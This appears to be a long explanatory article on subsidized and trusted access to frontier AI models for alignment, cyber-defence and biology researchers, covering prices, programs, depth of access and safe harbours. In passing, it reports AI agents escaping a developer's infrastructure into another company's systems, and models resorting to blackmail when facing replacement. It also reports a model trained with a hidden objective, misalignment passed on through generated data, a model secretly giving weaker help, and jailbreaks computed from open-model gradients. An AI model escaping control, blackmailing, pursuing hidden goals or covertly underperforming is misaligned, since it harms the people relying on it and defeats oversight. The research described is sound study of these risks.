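# Subsidized access to frontier AI models for alignment, security and defensive research

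## What is subsidized model access, and why might it favour safety work?

Subsidized model access means that an AI developer lets selected users work with its models for less than the usual price, or gives them models and functions that it withholds from other customers, to encourage a certain kind of work. The users are mainly alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, and defenders, who protect software and essential services from attack, though governments also receive access. The developers build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies, both run such programs and expanded them in 2026, chiefly for cybersecurity.

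OpenAI's offer to water utilities is an example of subsidized access. In 2026 attackers struck more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota and others in several more states, according to MeriTalk's *White House Launches Program to Secure Water Systems in Texas*. Of about 50,000 community water systems in the United States, 91% serve fewer than 10,000 people, according to the University of Chicago Cyber Policy Initiative's *DEF CON Franklin and National Rural Water Association Launch Water Watch Center* (2026). After attacks on the sector, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, access to its Daybreak cyber-defence program, and technical assistance (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 3 September 2026).

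A utility that accepts such an offer has its staff or contractors use the model through an API (application programming interface), a paid connection over which their software sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back. The utility does not receive a copy of the model. Developers charge by the token, which is roughly a short word or part of a longer one, and they usually charge more for tokens the model writes than for those it reads. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set the price of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding flaws in software, at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. At that list price, a review in which the model read two million tokens of code and settings and wrote 200,000 tokens of analysis would cost $75. Larger jobs cost far more, because a model working through a long task in many steps rereads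 much of its material many times. At the upper end, OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, from late 2026, reports that NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens in a month.

Usage credits cover these bills up to a set dollar amount, counted at list price. The developer gives up revenue and pays for the computing, which usually costs it less than the face value of the credits.

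Free tokens do not guarantee that a model will help with security work. If the utility's contractor asks the model to show how an intruder could get past a login page, a real intruder might send the same request in the same words. Developers therefore train their models to refuse some requests, run filters that block others, and monitor use. These safeguards also catch honest security work, so Anthropic lets professionals apply for reduced blocking through its Cyber Verification Program.

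### Four kinds of help in one package

The water offer combined several things that are worth keeping apart, because each removes a different obstacle.

A lower price helps people who have the skill and permission to use a model but lack the budget, such as an academic group whose experiment needs millions of model calls.

Permission helps people who could pay for a model but aren't allowed to buy it. Developers grant it by relaxing safeguards or by giving early use of an unreleased model, and they often call it trusted access because they verify users first. In OpenAI's Daybreak, the Blue tier gives defenders the company's mainline models for common defensive work, and the Red tier gives approved organizations specialized cyber models. The launch partners of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for securing widely used software, included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. These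 companies could afford Mythos Preview without a discount, but they needed Anthropic's consent to use it because Anthropic did not plan to release the model generally.

Depth of access matters most to researchers who study the model itself. An ordinary API customer has black-box access, which means they can send inputs and see outputs. Deeper access may let a researcher examine the model's internal computations or fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on chosen examples. A water utility can do without deeper access, but a researcher testing whether a model's stated reasons match the process that produced its answer may be unable to run the experiment without it, however much they pay.

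Human help and cash address a shortage of people. OpenAI paired Daybreak access with guided training and hands-on assistance in a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports the cyber defence of thousands of American public-sector organizations. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organizations alongside its April 2026 pledge of up to $100 million in credits. Open-source maintainers, who look after software that anyone may use and modify, can spend cash on hours of work. Much of that work is triage, which means checking a reported vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could use), rating its severity and deciding who must fix it. Credits can pay for a model to do part of the checking, but they cannot pay maintainers for their work.

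The effect of subsidized model access is hard to isolate when it is bundled with other help. OpenAI reported that teams used its support to review code and configurations, develop patches and confirm fixes while the water systems kept running. This is the company's own account, and the support combined credits, permission and expert assistance, so it doesn't show how much the credits contributed or whether a utility with credits alone would have fixed anything.

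### The argument, step by step

The case for subsidizing access runs as follows.

1. Skill at the frontier is largely general, so a developer can hardly train a model that is good at defending systems and poor at attacking them.
2. The developer can still choose who uses the model, for what purpose, at what price and from what date.
3. Its choice can separate protective users from dangerous ones, and the dangerous ones cannot quickly get equal help elsewhere.
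4. Price or permission was what held the protective work back.

If all four premises hold, subsidized access moves protective work ahead of the threat, even though the same technology helps both sides. Evidence could disprove any of them, and only the second depends mostly on how the service is built.

Anthropic's experience supports the claim that skill is general. The company attributed Mythos Preview's cyber abilities to its strong coding and reasoning skills, and said the same abilities make such models dangerous in the wrong hands and invaluable for finding and fixing flaws. To find a flaw, a model must work out what a piece of code does, and a working exploit is the most convincing proof that the flaw is real. Defenders and attackers both want that proof. Alignment work has a similar difficulty, since the programming skill needed to run a safety experiment can also be used to run one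 aimed at making models more powerful.

Specialized training complicates the claim but does not overturn it. In November 2026, OpenAI opened GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. OpenAI said the model beats its general model, GPT-6 Astra, on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which drew on reporting by CyberScoop and TechCrunch. A developer can therefore add skill in one field, but the added skill covers security as a whole, including finding vulnerabilities as well as writing patches. Training a model to write secure code, which OpenAI has also begun to do, looks like a better counterexample because attackers have much less use for that skill. The premise is therefore more reliable for finding flaws than for writing secure software.

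The premise about what holds protective work back looks weakest for small water utilities, the case that began this account. Philip Stupak, a former US assistant national cyber director, told a conference in October 2026 that these utilities typically have one to three technical employees, who cover several roles and rely heavily on contractors (MeriTalk, *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity*, 2026). A utility like this with unlimited free tokens may end up with a long list of flaws that nobody has time to fix. DEF CON Franklin, a volunteer project that grew out of a hacker conference, recruited nearly 450 experts over two years and paired many of them with utilities in seven states. Its organizers said this strengthened individual utilities but showed how hard it is to extend such help to 150,000 water and wastewater utilities. A model that drafts and tests patches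 could relieve part of the staff shortage, provided someone on site can judge and install them. When OpenAI launched its pilot, it acknowledged that access is only useful if defenders have training and support.

### Where the idea comes from

The aim behind these programs is called differential technological development. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, and that for some technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But he thought people could influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He proposed slowing the implementation of dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others. For example, vaccines should come before biological weapons, and defences against self-replicating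 nanomachines should come before many independent powers can build the machines.

In that essay, Bostrom counted developments that advance offence and defence equally as neutral for security, unless responsible countries make them, in which case those countries gain an advantage over potential enemies. The reasoning behind trusted access is similar, with verified users in place of responsible countries. The benefit then comes entirely from verified users having a capability that others lack, so it disappears once everyone has it.

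In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned Bostrom's proposal into a principle for research funders, regulators and companies. They distinguished technologies that increase a risk from three kinds that reduce it: defensive technologies, safety technologies and lower-risk substitutes. Their example of a substitute was low-emission energy, which reduces harm if it is developed early. Their approach requires that someone can anticipate or identify what a technology will do and can change its timing relative to others. They found that both are sometimes possible. In a revised abstract, they called the approach one lens among several and not a replacement for broader governance. They published the peer-reviewed version as *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024).

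Their framework fits subsidized access imperfectly because it sorts technologies, and a frontier model is a single technology with both protective and harmful uses. A funder can pay for vaccine research and decline to pay for work on a pathogen, but an AI company that wants the same effect has to sort its customers and their requests.

Structured access aims to allow good uses of a model while preventing harmful ones. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) defines it as a controlled, arm's-length interaction between a user and an AI system. The paper starts from the fact that a model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which people can use without holding a copy. Withholding some of the information is a poor way to control use. For example, Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive output, so they published it without the last piece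 of code needed to generate text. Users either could not generate text at all or found substitute code online and could use the model without restriction. Withholding the code could not prevent offensive output while still allowing good uses.

A developer that keeps the model on its own servers has more precise controls. Shevlane divided these into use controls, which govern who may use the system and for what, and controls on modification and reproduction, which stop users from removing the use controls or building a copy without them. The developer can vet applicants, offer different tiers to different users, cap the number of requests, watch for abuse and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. It can also give approved researchers deeper access. Shevlane suggested, for example, that a researcher could upload an analysis tool, which the developer would run on the model before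 sending back the results.

Shevlane wrote mainly about keeping harmful users out. The programs of 2026 use the same control over access to bring particular users in, and they also use price to do so. They face an objection that he addressed, which is that structured access concentrates power in developers, who may choose badly, may have a commercial interest in the choice, and may not be accountable to anyone for it. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the standards for access. He also doubted that open release spreads power as widely as its supporters suppose, since people who already have money, data or legal authority are often best placed to exploit a new tool. Outsiders would have to set the access standards he suggested, since a developer's freedom to award discounts and permissions does not provide them.

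### The "defender's window" of 2026

*The Defender's Window*, which OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in the summer of 2026, argues that defenders have only a few months to use the strongest models before attackers have similar capabilities. Brockman wrote it after a group of OpenAI's own AI agents broke out of the company's research infrastructure and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He took this as a preview of what ordinary attackers would soon be able to do. Earlier that year, OpenAI had begun to release its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, but other companies had published open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with cyber capabilities that he put only a few months behind the frontier. Brockman also hoped that AI might change the economics of security in the defenders' favour more lastingly, because models could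 learn to write very secure code and could produce mathematical proofs that software behaves as specified.

His own example weakens part of the case for special access. He asked ChatGPT Work, running a publicly available model, to assess his personal website. It found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour. Many were probably not exploitable alone, and a simple website is an easy test. Still, the work required no trusted status or subsidy, only an owner who thought to ask and had the authority to approve changes. Of the ten steps he recommended to other organizations, only the one on forensic investigation included applying for trusted access.

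On 27 August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies issued an open letter along similar lines. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) summarized it as a warning that organizations had only months to prepare. The letter, which OpenAI published as *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, sets out three principles: present security practice will not be enough, more defenders need AI with cyber skills, and the response must be collective and global. The signatories asked frontier AI companies for "responsible model access, significant funding, training, and hands-on support", which covers three of the four kinds of help. They asked governments to fund essential services that lack staff or budget and to expand trusted access faster. They also wrote that every organization should use capable, lower-cost models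 for broad coverage and keep frontier capabilities for the hardest problems.

That last piece of advice narrows the case for subsidy, since it implies that much defensive work does not need the most expensive models. Some signatories were also companies that sell the models and security products they recommended using more widely. The warning may still be true, but this is a reason to look for evidence from people with nothing to sell. A week later OpenAI pledged $1 billion in subsidized access for defenders, which Infosecurity Magazine (2026) linked to the warning. OpenAI aimed for defenders to use the full amount within six months, but the pledge does not show how much they have used.

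### Why it might not work

Subsidies may be too small to pay for finding and fixing security flaws. According to TechCrunch's reporting, as relayed by The Vanguard USA, OpenAI's search for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, cost $1.2 million. The credits offered to the affected states and water utilities came to at most $1 million. A utility's systems are far smaller than Linux, so the comparison does not prove that the credits are too small, but it shows how quickly a serious search can use up a sum that sounds generous. Someone also has to repair the flaws that the search finds.

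The money may also pay for work that would have happened anyway, so a subsidy should be judged by its additionality, meaning the work that would not happen without it. A large bank or software company has strong reasons to inspect its own code and can afford to, so free credits may only cover a bill it would have paid, while permission to use an unreleased model may make a considerable difference. Small utilities have less money, but some can get help elsewhere. In Texas, a federal and state pilot called Project Watershed 250 began in August 2026 to give participating water utilities free assessments, help with repairs and defensive tools. For a utility in that pilot, additionality is what model credits add to the help it can already get.

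Finally, the subsidies may help everyone about equally, which by Bostrom's reasoning would leave security unchanged. Developers learn from the work they support, and the improved models eventually reach other customers. Rival companies also release comparable models, some of them open-weight, and attackers can remove the safeguards from those. Some security researchers told TechCrunch that attackers using these modified models are already better equipped than defenders, because of the limits that remain on Daybreak Blue, the tier meant for defenders.

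## What do alignment and safety researchers get, and what can they not do with it?

Alignment researchers who get free access through an open application usually receive $1,000 in usage credits, which they can spend on models any customer can buy. A smaller number win fellowships, which include a stipend, a mentor and a much larger research budget. Neither group can normally inspect the inside of a closed model (one whose parameters stay on the developer's servers) or use it without safeguards, and for some kinds of safety research these limits matter more than the money.

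### Credits and their conditions

Through its Researcher Access Program, OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in API credits, which work on any of its publicly available models and expire after 12 months. It accepts proposals on alignment, robustness, misuse, fairness and the effects of AI on society, among other subjects. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants need an active affiliation with a university or another research organization, although nonprofits that do research may also apply. The company is most interested in people with little money or institutional support. It reviews applications every three months, so someone who applies in April waits for the June review and then another four to six weeks for the credits. Researchers who move to another university cannot transfer their credits and have to apply again.

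OpenAI's suggested topics include interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, such as how its models function mechanistically and what concepts they use. Credits alone are poorly suited to this work, because they let researchers test guesses about the mechanisms from outside but not observe them.

Anthropic runs a narrower program. Under the March terms in its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), it gives successful applicants $1,000 in credits, and more in rare cases, for work on AI safety and alignment topics that it considers a high priority. It reviews applications monthly, receives thousands a month and does not reply to applicants it rejects. The credits cover only standard models, with no fine-tuning and no unreleased models. Recipients must follow the same Usage Policy as everyone else, so Anthropic may act against an account that sends too many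 forbidden prompts, even if its owner is testing the safeguards. Researchers can separately request access to some retired models, which helps them repeat old experiments, but they pay the standard price.

Google's nearest equivalent is the Gemini Academic Program, described in *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research*. Faculty, research staff and PhD students can apply for credits and higher rate limits, which cap how fast an account can send requests. Google does not publish how much it grants. The program serves academic research in general, from robotics to rare diseases, and safety is one of several things that a proposed evaluation might measure.

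In July 2026, OpenAI also announced free ChatGPT access for 100,000 academic researchers, the trade publication R&D World reported. The offer is far larger than the credit programs but less useful for alignment experiments, because a chat window is poorly suited to sending the same question 3,000 times.

Before these application forms existed, developers gave access to a few people they picked. Anthropic has let selected safety and societal-impact researchers use Claude since 2022, before it sold the model. In 2023, OpenAI let some academics fine-tune GPT-4 when ordinary customers could not. It also let outsiders use the base version of GPT-4, the model before the training that turns it into an assistant. One participant in a 2026 online discussion, *Model access for third-parties*, recalled that messaging the company was enough to get access to the base version, though most people found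 it much less useful than the finished model.

OpenAI's largest early offer to alignment researchers was in cash. In December 2023 it announced the $10 million Superalignment Fast Grants, with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as a partner. The grants were named after OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. They ranged from $100,000 to $2 million for academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers, and graduate students could apply for $150,000 fellowships. Applications closed in February 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team that May after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. The small credit program continued, and OpenAI reopened applications for it in February 2025.

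### Fellowships

Leike moved to Anthropic, which lists him among the possible mentors in its Fellows Program. Fellows work full-time for four months on a safety question that interests the company and aim to publish the result. For the cohorts that started in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered a stipend of $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing. The computing budget totals about $60,000 over four months, or 60 times the usual credit grant. Applicants do not need a doctorate or published papers, but they need the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada because the company does not sponsor visas for fellows.

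More than 200 people have taken part in the program since early 2025, and Anthropic reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts later joined the company full-time. The program is therefore partly a way to recruit, which gives Anthropic a reason to pay for it beyond the research.

In April, OpenAI (2026) announced the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, a pilot running from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows will receive a monthly stipend, computing support and mentoring from the company, but OpenAI gave no sums. They must produce something substantial, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. They will receive API credits "but will not have internal system access."

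Anthropic's fellows also experiment mostly on open-source models and public APIs, which an outsider with the same budget could use. Unlike ordinary credit recipients, they have money to rent computers for running and retraining open-weight models, and they talk regularly with people who build frontier models.

### What $1,000 of credits can do

Credits are best suited to behavioural tests, in which a researcher puts a model in many situations and scores what it does. In one project, Anthropic fellows tested 16 frontier models in simulated companies where they could send emails and read sensitive information. When faced with replacement or a conflict with their goals, models from a range of developers resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail. A researcher can run an experiment like this by sending prompts and reading replies.

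The credit program does not cover Claude Mythos Preview, but that model's list price gives a sense of scale. A 1,000-token prompt with a reply of the same length would cost 15 cents, so $1,000 would pay for about 6,700 exchanges. That is enough for a careful small study, but automated testing uses up the money faster. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, one model acts as an auditor and simulates scenarios, a second responds, and a third reads the transcripts and scores the behaviour, so a researcher who runs all three through an API pays for all three.

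Using a model as a research assistant can cost even more. If it rereads 100,000 tokens of code and notes at every step, each step costs $2.50 before the model writes anything, unless the developer discounts repeated text. The grant would run out within 400 steps, which might be enough for help with a few experiments but not for daily use.

Other tasks need a kind of access that no amount of credits can buy. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, divided access into five categories: sampling (sending prompts and receiving output), fine-tuning, inspecting a model's internals, modifying them, and getting background information such as training data. They reviewed published research and interviewed researchers to learn which fields need which category. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous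 AI Audits*, similarly matched testing techniques to the access they need. Comparing both papers with the terms of the credit programs gives roughly this picture.

| Research task | Access it needs | Do credits provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Repeated sampling | Yes, until the money runs out |
| Red-teaming (trying to provoke harmful behaviour) | Sampling, plus permission to send forbidden requests | Partly, because usage policies still apply |
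| Research assistance | Sampling with long inputs | Yes for small jobs, unless safeguards interfere |
| Measuring how close a model came to another answer | Probabilities of possible outputs | Only where the API returns them |
| Testing how further training changes behaviour | Fine-tuning | Not from Anthropic; from OpenAI only for models it lets customers tune |
| Computing attacks from the model's own mathematics | Gradients | No |
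| Interpretability | Reading and altering internal computations | No |
| Finding abilities that safeguards conceal | A version without safeguards | No |
| Tracing a behaviour to its origin | Training data and earlier versions | No |

Gradients show how a small change in an input or a parameter would change the output. An attacker can use them to calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to break a model, instead of guessing.

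Alignment researchers would also like to compare models' answers with their reasoning traces, the text that recent models write before answering. OpenAI has withheld the raw traces from API customers since its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, and provides summaries instead. These summaries may omit reasoning about whether to cheat.

### One experiment at each level of access

Casper and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Their question is whether a model answers differently when users mention that they are conservative or liberal.

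A researcher with credits can begin straight away. She writes a set of factual questions about a topic such as the minimum wage, sends each one twice with a different political self-description, and compares the replies. If they differ in the expected direction, she has found sycophancy and can publish examples. She learns much less if they don't. At the price used above, $1,000 pays for about 3,300 pairs. If none of them shows the effect, she can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,100. A model that answers a million such questions a day could still give about 900 sycophantic replies daily. Her result also covers only prompts like hers, and not, for example, prompts from a user who names a favourite newspaper but never mentions politics.

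Access to output probabilities makes it easier to test whether a model answers two groups differently. If the model answers yes 50% of the time to one group and 55% of the time to the other, a researcher counting replies would need about 1,600 from each group to detect the difference reliably. If the API reports the probability of each possible next word, she can read the difference from a single reply to each version of the question. This works less well for a model that reasons before answering, because the probability of its final word depends on the reasoning it has just written.

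She could use fine-tuning to test how deep the habit goes, by training a copy of the model to treat both groups alike and then training it on a few flattering examples to see how quickly the old behaviour returns. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely removed the safety measures in large language models, so a model's ordinary replies can be a poor guide to what it has learned. Anthropic's credits would not let her fine-tune the model.

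If she could read the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, she could train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from them. Casper and colleagues point out that it would be informative if the classifier failed. A model whose activations contain no information about the user's politics cannot tailor its replies to them, so this failure would be better evidence against pandering than any number of replies that show none. It would not be proof, because the classifier may be too weak to detect the information. She would learn less if the classifier succeeded, since the model may represent the user's politics without using them in its replies. To find out, she would have to remove that information from the activations and see whether the replies change.

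Even then she would not know where the sycophancy came from. Perhaps the people who rated the model's answers during training preferred the ones that agreed with them. To check, she would need the ratings and copies of the model from before and after that stage, which only the developer has.

### How much depth does safety research need?

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors, who check AI systems for risks, should not rely on black-box access. There are too many possible inputs to test, so auditors choose the ones they think are relevant and miss failures that nobody imagined. They cannot study the model separately from the filters around it, and the model's explanations of its answers tend not to match how it produced them. When auditors find a problem, the main fix their results support is training the model on the bad examples, which may leave the cause in place.

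*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box testing. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and lists its advantages: the results show how the system would behave in practice, the method works on any kind of model, and it carries less risk than deeper access. Both papers accept that some audits need more than black-box access, and they differ mainly in the problems they focus on. A regulator who wants to know whether a hiring tool treats applicants unequally can learn a lot by submitting applications. For a rare or deliberately hidden behaviour, black-box results are much weaker evidence, because a model can pass every test the auditor thinks of.

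Anthropic tested the second case directly in 2025 by training a model to pursue a hidden objective and asking four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only use it through an API failed. It is hard to generalize from four teams and one deliberately altered model, and the result does not show whether the weights or the data helped more, because the successful teams had both. Anthropic later released an open-source replication of the altered model, so outsiders can now repeat the exercise with full access.

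Bucknall and Trager found that sampling was enough for many current evaluations of capabilities and safety, preferably after some fine-tuning, but that interpretability often required both reading and changing a model's internals. The researchers they interviewed also chose projects to fit the access they could get, and some dropped research on behaviours that only the most capable models show. A count of published papers would not show these effects.

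Their remedy was a research API, a service that would give trusted researchers more access than customers get without handing over the model. It would return output probabilities, allow fine-tuning, keep old versions available and offer families of related models for comparison. Casper and colleagues propose going further with what they call de facto white-box access, in which an auditor can run any analysis on the model remotely but cannot copy its parameters.

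Developers have reasons to hesitate over giving researchers access, because anyone who obtains a model's parameters can run it without safeguards, and a leak would give away trade secrets. The US telecommunications agency NTIA listed security risks to developers among the main risks of giving third parties access. A research API lowers these risks but does not remove them. Casper and colleagues note that outsiders may be able to reconstruct the parameters from seemingly harmless information, such as the product of a model's weights and certain activations. They suggest letting developers object to particular requests and have someone adjudicate the dispute. For unrestricted access, they prefer secure rooms at the developer's offices, with confidentiality agreements, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities.

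Security cannot fully explain the terms of the credit programs, though. Anthropic says it excludes unreleased models and policy exemptions to keep a free, high-volume program sustainable and to protect the safety and integrity of its systems. Vetting each person who wants to do something unusual takes staff time, and a $1,000 grant hardly justifies much of it. The company does give deeper access where it has fewer and better-known partners. For example, it has given government testers completely unprotected versions of its models. Independent academics may lack deeper access more because nobody at the company has the job of arranging it than because it would be impossible to provide safely.

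Little of this had become standard by 2026. In May, RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, brought together about 40 experts from AI companies, evaluation organizations and policy institutes. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* described access as fragmented and largely dependent on private companies, with no shared definition of what access should include.

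### Safe harbours

Researchers can also lose the access they have. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the terms of service of leading AI companies prohibited much of the testing that reveals flaws, including attempts to get past safeguards. To their knowledge, researchers doing public-interest work had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image generator Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of one artist who showed that it reproduced copyrighted images, and gave him no warning or explanation. The paper's account of how researchers respond to this risk comes from informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues. The paper acknowledges that this sample leaves out people who never started such research, so it may understate how many the rules discourage.

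They asked companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows its rules for disclosing flaws. American researchers worry mainly about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorized access to computers, and a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act on getting around technical protections. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would make reasonable efforts not to suspend accounts used for such research, and would reinstate any it suspended wrongly.

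A malicious user could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues respond that the protection would depend on conduct, which investigators could examine afterwards, so anyone who broke the disclosure rules would lose it. That works well for lawsuits but less well for account suspensions, because the model may already have given a dangerous answer by the time anyone examines the conduct. For suspensions, they propose that universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for misuse under their accounts, or at least that companies set up a transparent appeals process. The companies' promises would not protect anyone from criminal prosecution, which only governments can rule out.

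OpenAI responded to an early draft of Longpre and colleagues' paper by extending its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though the researchers found its scope somewhat ambiguous. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) repeated the call for safe harbours and urged policymakers to create an access program run by an independent intermediary. The credit programs have changed less. OpenAI still holds recipients to its usage policies and tells anyone who thinks their research led to a ban to appeal through its help centre. Anthropic refers people who want to break its safeguards to a bug bounty program, which pays for reports of flaws. Anthropic can also exempt researchers from its policy if they already work closely with an employee who starts an internal approval process.

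That exemption helps the people who get it, but it is close to what Longpre and colleagues feared. They reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into its programs. Researchers who lack contacts, or whose findings a company would rather not see, are in a weaker position.

### Safeguards against AI development

A new kind of safeguard affected researchers directly in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Critics found a paragraph in its 319-page system card, the document that describes a model's safety testing, in which Anthropic said the model would give weaker help with some requests without telling the user. The limits applied to cutting-edge AI development, such as building infrastructure for training large models (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic reasoned that recent models could speed up their own development, in a passage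 quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). Limiting their help would also avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms, which already forbade using Claude to build competing models.

A hidden limit is worse for a scientist than a refusal, because someone who measures how well Fable 5 can write training code, or uses it to build an alignment experiment, cannot tell whether the model is weak or its answer was deliberately weakened. After a day or two of protest, Anthropic apologized and made the limits visible. Flagged requests would now visibly go to an older model, Opus 4.8. The company explained that it had chosen hidden limits because users can probe visible ones for weaknesses, so visible safeguards take longer to build, while hidden ones can be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests. By that logic, visible limits block more legitimate work.

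*Model access for third-parties*, written later that month, predicted that safeguards would matter little, citing a lack of known complaints from outside safety researchers that refusals were blocking their work. Several people soon replied with examples. One researcher said that cyber safeguards had become a huge problem, even on Opus 4.8, for work on AI control, which studies how to keep untrustworthy models from doing harm. A strategy researcher at Forethought, a research nonprofit, reported being blocked reasonably often while reviewing documents. Another participant had a question about an essay blocked, and others disagreed about whether the biology filter or the AI-development filter was responsible. These are anecdotes from a self-selected group, but several of the people involved do the kind of work that the subsidies are meant to encourage.

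Cybersecurity defenders can apply for relaxed safeguards, but a participant in the same discussion knew of no equivalent for the limits on AI development. Anthropic offers vetted users Mythos 5.1, which has the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.1 but blocks less. It is meant for sensitive cybersecurity and biology research, and according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, only selected American organizations could use it in September 2026.

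*Model access for third-parties* ranks five obstacles for outsiders, starting with the one likely to become most severe: companies not releasing their best models, delays in release, safeguards, cost, and the lack of fine-tuning. Credits address cost, which it ranks fourth. One reply objected that the ranking suits people who use AI to do research better than people who study AI itself, for whom fine-tuning and access to internals matter far more.

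### Working on open-weight models instead

Researchers who need deeper access than sampling can get it today by downloading a model. Longpre and colleagues noted in 2024 that much independent testing focused on Meta's Llama 2, partly because researchers could test it without an account that might be suspended. Fellows at Anthropic have released tools that trace the steps open models take to reach an answer. In another project, on what they called subliminal learning, they had a model that loved owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on the numbers alone. The second model also came to prefer owls. The effect could transmit misaligned behaviour too, survived rigorous filtering of the data, and appeared only when both models came from the same base model. This experiment requires training the second model, so researchers could not run it with sampling alone.

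Findings from open models can carry over to closed ones. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them on an open-source model and then trying them on the closed ones. Interpretability results are harder to confirm, because a circuit found in one model may not exist in another, and nobody outside the company can check without access to the closed model's internals. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees faced a harder version of this problem with abilities that appear only in the largest models. Open-weight releases have since come within months of the frontier in some areas, which reduces the problem, but it remains for models such as Mythos, which most alignment researchers can neither download nor buy access to.

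## What do defenders in cybersecurity and biology get?

Cyber defenders get much more funding and much broader model access than alignment researchers. The usual grant for an alignment project is $1,000. In December 2026, OpenAI and Amazon announced credits worth $50,000 for each eligible organization. Approved defenders can also use models with fewer safeguards, including some that developers withhold from ordinary customers. Approval in one field does not carry over to another. For example, Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards on even for its most trusted security customers.

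### From $1 million to $1 billion

OpenAI's first fund for defenders was the Cybersecurity Grant Program, which opened in 2023 with $1 million. OpenAI offered the money in increments of $10,000, as API credits, cash or an equivalent. It excluded offensive-security projects and gave priority to applicants with a clear plan for sharing their results. It suggested ideas such as automatic patching and honeypots (decoy systems that lure attackers).

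In February 2026, OpenAI pledged ten times as much through the same program: $10 million in API credits for teams that had already found and fixed flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In April it named four specialists as initial recipients: Socket and Semgrep, which work on the security of software components, and Calif and Trail of Bits, which research vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) justified the pledge by pointing to organizations without round-the-clock security teams, which would benefit indirectly from the specialists' work on software they use.

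In April, Anthropic's Project Glasswing offered a still larger sum, up to $100 million in credits for Claude Mythos Preview. It began with 11 outside launch partners and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. In June it grew from about 50 members to roughly 200, according to Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*. New members had to meet Anthropic's security criteria. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In December, Anthropic still gave the pledge as up to $100 million. Shared evenly, that would be at most about $2 million for each of the first 50 members, or $500,000 for each of 200.

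Anthropic gave $4 million in cash as part of Glasswing. Of that, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, two open-source security efforts, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation.

In August Anthropic added $35 million in credits through its Defender Advantage Fund. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) set out three uses for the credits: patching live flaws in widely used open-source projects, automating that work in ways other projects can copy, and trying designs that resist whole classes of attack. The company planned to start with a few larger pilot grants and name the first recipients within weeks.

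OpenAI's $1 billion pledge followed less than two weeks later. It was 100 times the size of the company's February pledge.

| Date | Giver and program | Face value | Recipients | Models | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI, Cybersecurity Grant Program | $1 million in credits, cash or equivalents | Defensive projects | Not specified | None stated |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI, same program | $10 million in credits | Teams with a record of fixing flaws | Not specified | None stated |
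| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic, Project Glasswing | Up to $100 million in credits, plus $4 million in cash | About 50 organizations, then roughly 200; the cash went to open-source bodies | Claude Mythos Preview | End of the model's research preview |
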